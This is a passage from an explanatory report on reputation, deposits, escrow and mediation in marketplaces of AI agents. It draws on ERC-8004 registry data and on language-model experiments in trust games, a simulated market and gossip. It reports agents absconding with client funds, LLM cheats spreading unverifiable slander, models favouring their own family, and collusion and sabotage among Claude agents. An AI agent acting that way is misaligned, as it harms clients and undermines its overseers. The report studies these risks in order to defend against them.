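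A shared source of money doesn't prove a shared owner. Two strangers may have withdrawn their first coins from the same exchange, or a platform may have paid the fees of all its users. In their summary, Xiong and colleagues say the flagged reviewers showed coordinated Sybil behaviour, but elsewhere they refer more cautiously to "candidate" groups.

The behaviour of some groups supports the stronger description. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with one funder wrote 90 reviews of just three agents, and 89% of these gave a score of 100. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never did anything again. (This operator sent the money through a smart contract, so the main count probably misses the group.)

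Bought praise doesn't explain all the flagged reviews, however. Among Ethereum agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, as bought praise would. On BNB Smart Chain, they had lowered it by 9 points, which looks more like automated rating or an attack on rivals than owners praising their own agents.

Some of the evidence against the scores doesn't depend on the flags. Reviews cost almost nothing and rarely come with proof of a job. For 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two average scores were practically uncorrelated (0.05). Nearly all these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation, but a client still couldn't have used one score to predict the other. The study didn't examine whether manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money.

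Xiong and colleagues recommend that the next version of the standard should:

- use one test of whether an agent is active, and hide those that fail
- set a unit and range for each label, and only average reviews with the same label
- replace the simple average with a median or something similar, and limit each reviewer's influence (one reviewer on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times)
- require each review to refer to a verified payment or task
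- make influence more expensive when more money depends on the score, for example by taking a deposit from reviewers
- group reviewers who share a funder or a verified identity, and cap each group's influence

They haven't tested these changes. The payment rule would work only if the registry checked the payments itself, because anyone can fill in the proof-of-payment field. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the reviews that claimed proof of payment, the same share as among reviews with no evidence.

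Even when a payment is real, an owner may have paid itself. If an owner's fake client pays the owner's translator $60, the owner still has the $60. A 5% marketplace commission would make each fake job cost $3, so a hundred would cost $300, compared with 27 cents for a hundred reviews on Base. Grouping reviewers by funder would catch fewer forgers once they learned to fund each account separately.

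### When a good record makes cheating pay

An agent that earned its record honestly can still use it to steal. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent's record has a score and a maturity, which measures how much evidence supports the score. Both bring in business. The agent can keep earning fees on that business, or take clients' money and start again with a poor record. A better record therefore increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and how much it could steal.

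Suppose clients entrust the agent with *v* dollars of business each period. It earns a fee of *f* per dollar and could steal a share *θ*. It values next period's money at *δ* times this period's, restarting costs it *k*, and its business under the new identity will be worth *W* from next period. If records change very slowly, the agent stays honest when

*fv*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *θv* − *k* + *δW*

The left side is the value of its honest fees, now and in the future. The right side is what it gains by absconding.

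In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, the agent earns 6 cents per dollar and could steal 70. If *δ* is 0.9, each extra dollar of regular business adds 0.06/0.1 = 60 cents to the value of staying honest and 70 cents to the value of absconding, so a better record makes the agent less trustworthy. With their baseline cost of restarting, it stays honest until it handles about 45% of the most business it could ever attract, and then absconds. If *δ* is 0.95, the extra dollar adds $1.20 to the value of staying honest, so a better record makes the agent more trustworthy. Gatta and colleagues note that *δ* is higher when clients arrive more often, because the agent waits less time for its next fee.

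In the model, absconding is also more tempting if the agent can keep part of its old record afterwards. A marketplace should therefore attach a proven theft to the agent's identity instead of averaging it with hundreds of good reviews.

### What deposits change

A deposit deters absconding less well if the agent could have earned a lot on the money elsewhere. Suppose *δ* is 0.95 and the agent could earn 7.5% a period on its money. Each dollar of deposit takes $1 off the gain from absconding but 0.075/0.05 = $1.50 off the value of staying honest, so the deposit makes absconding more tempting. If the agent could earn only 1% elsewhere, each dollar would take just 20 cents off the value of staying honest, and the deposit would make absconding less tempting.

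Gatta and colleagues show that when records change very slowly, a larger deposit never makes an honest agent cheat, as long as honest work stays profitable after the cost of the deposit. They leave open what happens when that cost makes honest work unprofitable. A marketplace can make this less likely by paying interest on deposits.

In the model, a larger deposit also never increases an honest agent's effort and may reduce it, because extra business is worth less when it ties up more money. The marketplace should therefore set the deposit just high enough to prevent theft. A high score can also reduce effort, since there is less to gain from raising it further. A longer record can increase effort, because clients respond more strongly to a good score based on a lot of evidence.

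### Working out the limit

A simplified case shows how much money clients can safely leave with an agent. Suppose the agent earns $10 a week and values next week's money at 95% of this week's. If it absconds, its new identity earns nothing for five weeks, including the current one, and then $10 a week again. Absconding therefore costs it

10 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴) = about $45

The agent is tempted to abscond when it could keep more than $45. If it would also forfeit a $30 deposit, the limit rises to $75. If it had only a 50% chance of forfeiting the deposit, the limit would be $60. The cost of tying up the deposit would lower these limits slightly.

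The limit depends heavily on how long a new identity takes to recover:

| Weeks without income after absconding | Limit with no deposit | Limit with a $30 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $40 |
| 5 | $45 | $75 |
| 10 | $80 | $110 |
| 20 | $128 | $158 |
| Permanently | $200 | $230 |

If fake reviews let the owner rebuild a record in one week instead of five, the limit without a deposit falls from $45 to $10. An owner could do better still by preparing a second identity before abandoning the first. If the second could take over all the business immediately, only the deposit would deter the owner.

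The limit applies to the total the agent holds, not to each client's share. If ten clients each pay $8 in advance, the agent holds $80 and has reason to abscond despite its $30 deposit. Each client may still think its own $8 is too little to steal. Clients can't see this danger unless the marketplace publishes the total.

An agent can safely hold more money as it earns more. With no deposit and a five-week recovery, the limit is about 4.5 weeks' earnings, so an agent that earns $100 a week could hold about $450. Theft becomes a danger when the money an agent holds grows faster than its earnings. For example, if the translator starts paying suppliers on clients' behalf for a 2% fee and handles $5,000 a week, it earns $100 a week but could steal $5,000.

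### Warning signs and defences

All the signs below can have innocent explanations. For example, an honest agent that is successful will also receive more prepaid orders. The defences therefore mostly limit what an agent can gain by cheating, so nobody has to prove that it plans to.

| Warning sign | Possible abuse | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers share a funder, or rate a few agents and then disappear | Fake accounts are praising the agent | Count each group as one reviewer |
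| Reviews have no payments behind them | The reviewers never hired the agent | Count only reviews with a payment that the marketplace has checked |
| A new agent builds a long record within days | The owner is replacing an abandoned identity | Raise the agent's limits gradually, however many reviews it has |
| The identity has a new owner | A buyer wants to exploit somebody else's record | Treat the agent as a newcomer |
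| Prepaid orders grow much faster than completed ones | The owner is collecting money before leaving | Cap the total the agent can hold, or use escrow |
| The agent handles larger sums for the same fee | It has more to steal but no more to lose | Increase the deposit with the sums it holds |
| The owner withdraws a deposit while jobs are unfinished | The owner is preparing to leave | Hold the deposit until the time for complaints has passed |
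| The record contains only easy tasks | The agent has avoided jobs that would expose it | Record how hard each job was, and test the agent on a difficult one |

Selling an identity is a particular risk under ERC-8004 because the reviews belong to the token and go to whoever buys it. An honest owner who is leaving the market can sell a good record to someone who plans to use it to steal from clients.

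A record of easy tasks reveals little about ability. Suppose good translators succeed at 99% of easy jobs and bad ones at 97%. A hundred easy successes multiply the odds that a translator is good by (0.99/0.97)¹⁰⁰, or about 7.7. If good translators succeed at 90% of hard jobs and bad ones at 45%, each hard success doubles the odds, so three of them multiply the odds by eight, slightly more than all hundred easy ones.

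Success on easy tasks is even weaker evidence of honesty. Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks partly by how hard it is to check the result. Even a dishonest agent has reason to do a job properly if the client can check it instantly, so a perfect record on such jobs is little help in predicting how the agent will behave when the client can't check. A marketplace could record how easily the client could check each job, along with how much money the agent held. The importer could then see whether the translator had ever had a chance to cheat and not taken it.

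## Choosing mechanisms for AI agents

Most research on deposits, contracts and reputation is about people, and AI agents may respond differently. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by placing language models in trust games, prisoner's dilemmas and simulated markets.

### How language models treat strangers

Yan and colleagues measured how 20 language models expect an unknown trustee to behave. They showed each model five past rounds of the investment game and asked what share of the tripled money the next trustee would return. They then used the answer to generate five new rounds, asked again, and repeated this 30 times. Each model's answers settled around its own default expectation, whatever figures the first five rounds contained.

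People return 37% on average in trust games. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns. GPT-4.1's expectations also predicted its own returns as a trustee slightly better than the human figures did.

GPT-4.1 also predicted that trustees would return more to trustors described as warm or competent. The predicted share of the tripled money was 18% for a trustor described as neither, 20% for one described as only competent, 35% for one described as only warm, and 45% for one described as both. A trustor who sends $10 would get back about $5.50 if described as neither and $13.40 if described as both. Anyone can write a warm description of themselves, so an agent that responds this way is easy to manipulate.

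In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3) and tried to build trust between them. In some trials the copies had a friendly chat for three rounds, and in others the researchers told one copy that it had long worked with the other. They then measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, with investment games, and by testing whether one copy could change the other's answer to a contentious question.

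The methods that most improved the questionnaire answers were often not the ones that made a model invest more or change its mind, and some of the correlations between these three measures were strongly negative. Every method made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments were identical. Without any trust-building, two of the three models invested a smaller share of their budget when it rose from $10 to $100,000, and for one of them the share fell from 58% to 33%.

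The importer would therefore learn little by asking its purchasing agent how much it trusts a seller. It should instead test how much the agent will pay in advance after a friendly conversation, using realistic sums.

Developers can also train a model to treat strangers in a certain way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else it deals with. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Claude should be courteous to AI agents that aren't its principals if they are courteous too. It needn't follow their instructions, and it should judge from the context how to treat them.

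Claude should also almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. One reason Askell and colleagues give is that Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game". A lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in Claude everywhere.

A published document like this shows a trustor what the developer intended, though Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it. The trustor would also need to confirm that the agent runs on Claude and find out what its owner has told it to do. Some models may also favour their own kind. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models from their own family than for others.

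### Comparing four mechanisms

A marketplace can't rely on good training when anyone may bring an agent. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, therefore told every agent to maximise its own points, then compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation pay. They used five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, took part both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made six kinds of agent. The agents played four games:

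- a prisoner's dilemma
- a trust game in which both players choose at the same moment
- a public goods game, in which three players can each keep a point or put it into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and both receive the lower one, except that if the prices differ, $2 passes from the player who named the higher price to the other

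Under repetition, the same agents kept playing each other and could see the last three rounds. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw each new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

For mediation, each agent proposed a rule for a mediator to follow, the agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to let the winning mediator act for it. Contracts worked similarly, but the agents proposed payments between players based on their actions, such as compensation from anyone who defected.

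Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation between selfish players, as long as repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputations include the fuller history. The agents' actual results varied widely. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which owners gradually switch to the models that earn more.

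| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used step-by-step reasoning. When a mechanism was in place, agents mostly explained their choices in terms of self-interest, so they seem to have cooperated because it benefited them.

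Contracts initially beat mediation mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to use the mediator when they should have. The best move was easier to see once a contract was in force. Contracts' advantage disappeared in the simulation as owners abandoned the weaker models.

However, contracts didn't benefit all models equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if every player had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice, averaged 0.56, and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. A firm should therefore check both that its agent bargains over a contract's terms and that the other side will honor them.

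Reputation did poorly partly because the agents used the records badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. In their explanations, they often mentioned uncertainty about the other players but never reciprocity. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, agents tended to cooperate more when they saw fewer past rounds.

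### A market with more and more cheats

CoopEval's games were short, and the agents knew every payoff exactly. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a wider set of mechanisms in a simulated market that ran for 200 rounds. Eighteen agents using DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it received of a good it needed. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each good it needed therefore gained a net 4 points.

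The agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. All agents could send private and public messages, and they remembered how each partner had treated them. After round 50, Ng and Shen added four cheats, which were simple programs that always stole. They added four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, when cheats made up 16 of the 34 agents.

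The table shows how many points the average honest agent earned:

| Mechanism added to communication | Rounds 1–50 (no cheats) | Rounds 151–200 (16 cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Choosing new neighbours, with public scores | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| A regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
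| Public reputation | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Contracts, the best mechanism in CoopEval, did worse in the market than communication alone. Agents made 2,717 trades when they could use contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only communicate. In CoopEval, the agents voted once on a proposal, and the game made the payments automatically. In the market, two agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each trade, and either could still break it for a 6-point penalty.

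Partners rejected 723 of the 4,817 contracts that agents proposed and let another 725 expire. Ng and Shen think agents saw the penalty for breaking a contract as a risk, especially since they could trade without one. Agents broke 708 (21%) of the 3,330 contracts that came due, which may have discouraged their partners from signing more. The penalty was the same for contracts of any size, so it may have been too small to protect large trades.

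More than half of the contracts' shortfall arose in the first 50 rounds, when there were no cheats and honest agents didn't yet need protection. By the last 50 rounds, when nearly half the agents were cheats, contracts did slightly better than communication alone. Contracts may therefore be worth using only when cheats are common.

The reputation scores had a design fault. Every agent began with a perfect 1.0, so a new cheat scored as high as an honest veteran. After each trade, the new score was 90% of the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent had delivered. A new cheat's score therefore fell only to 0.9 after one theft, and it took seven thefts in a row to bring it below 0.5 (0.9⁷ is 0.48). Under the Beta formula, a newcomer starts at 0.50 and drops to 0.33 after a single failure. The market's agents could, however, also see how many trades each agent had made.

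Mediation avoided these problems. It took one action and cost nothing. If both sides used the mediator, neither could steal. The agents sent 58% of their trades through it, and nobody stole in the rest. A real mediator would probably charge a fee, and it could make mistakes or take bribes. It would also find it much harder to judge a translation than to check a swap of standard goods.

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with ones that used DeepSeek-V3 to plan attacks on the mediated market. The most damaging version cost honest agents 13% of their earnings. Its cheats mentioned real trades that anyone could check, then added unverifiable claims, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for somebody else. In rounds 51 to 100, trade between honest agents fell by 29%. It didn't collapse, because honest agents that still dealt with each other could use the mediator. Ng and Shen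 didn't try these attacks on the other mechanisms.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so small differences in the table may be chance. The first version of the smarter cheats appeared to raise honest agents' earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that those cheats gave others more chances to trade, but the increase could also be random variation between runs. The gaps between communication alone, contracts and reputation are all smaller than 14%. Mediation's 29% lead over communication alone is more convincing, particularly because mediation also did well in CoopEval.

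### Judging partners through gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents could build reputations themselves, without a marketplace to record them. Its main game is the standard model of indirect reciprocity, in which a gift costs the donor *c* and is worth a larger amount *b* to the recipient. No two agents meet twice, and each agent alternates between donor and recipient.

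A selfish donor will give only if refusing would cost it a gift in the next round. If next round's money is worth *γ* times this round's, that gift is worth *γb* today, so giving pays when *γb* ≥ *c*, or

*γ* ≥ *c*/*b*

If a gift costs $1 and is worth $3 to the recipient, *γ* must be at least one third for a selfish donor to give. The donor must also expect others to hear about a refusal and act on it, and nobody can know which round will be the last. Even then, a selfish donor will refuse if everyone else refuses no matter what they hear, so the theory can't predict whether real agents will cooperate.

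In the experiments, *γ* was 0.99. After each round, the recipient could send everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, some approving and some critical. Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models and ran each condition five times:

| Model | Type | Gifts without gossip | Gifts with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
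| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased giving for every model, though the three lowest figures in the last column varied a lot between runs. On average, chat and reasoning models gave about equally often when they could gossip. They differed more when giving wasn't in the donor's interest. If the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some chat models gave often. The reasoning models also responded more strongly to changes in the value of future rounds. They usually criticised donors that refused, whereas the chat models mostly made neutral comments.

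Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives, whereas earlier research had suggested that it makes them less cooperative. A marketplace's rules, good or bad, therefore matter more when its agents use reasoning models.

Zhu and colleagues added two cheating agents that praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the cheats still earned less than the honest agents, which compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents that repeatedly refused to give.

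When the researchers replaced the written gossip with an unexplained 1 or 0, giving fell sharply. With several models, it stayed lower than with written gossip even after the researchers explained that 1 was good.

### Why the studies disagree about reputation

Reputation helped only a little in CoopEval and appeared to do slight harm in Ng and Shen's market, but it greatly increased cooperation in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments. One likely reason is that the agents differed in how much they already knew about their partners. Without gossip, the agents in those experiments knew nothing about a new partner, so any news was useful. Agents in the market could already warn each other and remember past trades with their neighbours, so a public score could add less.

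The reputations also took different forms. CoopEval's agents saw a list of moves, which lacks context, as image scoring does. The fuller history supplied that context, but the models handled it badly. In the market, the score made new cheats look more trustworthy than they were. Gossip contained a witness's judgement of what had happened, which may have been easier to act on.

The mix of agents may also matter. Zhu and colleagues tested one model at a time, so the agents in a group, apart from any cheats they added, probably read a message the same way. CoopEval mixed strong and weak models, as real marketplaces will, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to spoil a reputation system for everyone.

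Agents must also understand that a good reputation is valuable. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained simpler programs by trial and error and added each program's reputation, from −1 to 1, directly to its reward. Defecting gained a program 1 point a round, while falling from the best reputation to the worst lowered its reward by 2. The programs cooperated in about 95% of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, compared with almost none without reputation. A language model told only to maximise its points has to work out the future value of its reputation for itself.

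None of these experiments shows which explanation matters most. They also made reputation look more reliable than it would be in an open market, because agents couldn't abandon a name with a bad reputation or create accounts to praise themselves, as many reviewers on the ERC-8004 registry appear to have done. A marketplace should therefore test its reputation scores with the models its clients use, and let some sellers in the test open new accounts.

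### Matching the mechanism to the deal

Mechanisms that help agents trust each other can also help them collude against outsiders, as Tewolde and colleagues warn. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Cassel and colleagues add that models' consideration for each other could make it easier for misaligned agents to work together.

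For the $60 translation, the importer can't judge the work, may never hire the translator again, and can't stop the translator's owner from taking a new name. Escrow with an independent translator as judge suits this deal because it doesn't depend on future business. If the importer has contracts to translate every week, it can start with small batches and check some at random, which may cost less than having a judge review every job.

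Ng and Shen tested most of their mechanisms separately, but a marketplace can combine several. The table shows the conditions that suit each one:

| Mechanism | Size of the stake | Chance of meeting again | How far others can observe conduct | How lasting identities are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small first deals that grow | Always less than the partner would lose by leaving | High | The client can tell good work from bad | Starting again under a new name is costly |
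| Random checks | Small enough that the risk of losing the client outweighs the gain from cheating | High | The client can check a sample of the work | Starting again under a new name is costly |
| Public reputation or gossip | Less than a good name is worth | Low with the same client, but high with others who hear the news | Clients can judge the work and have reason to report honestly | Long-lasting, with few fake accounts |
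| Escrow | No more than the payment held | Any | A neutral judge can check the work before releasing the money | Can be short-lived |
| Deposit | Large, if the deposit is big enough for the chance of proof | Any | A judge can prove a breach and seldom blames honest parties | Can be short-lived, if the deposit stays locked until complaints are settled |
| Mediator | Up to what the mediator can be trusted with | Any | The mediator can check what each side hands over | Can be short-lived for the parties, but not for the mediator |
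| Contract with penalties | Large enough to justify the negotiation | Any | A court or program can establish a breach | The owner is traceable, or has assets within reach |
| Inspecting the partner's program | Large enough to justify the cost | Any | The client can read or simulate the program and confirm that the same one does the job | Can be short-lived |
| Refusing to deal | More than anyone could repay | Low | Nobody would discover a breach in time | Disposable |
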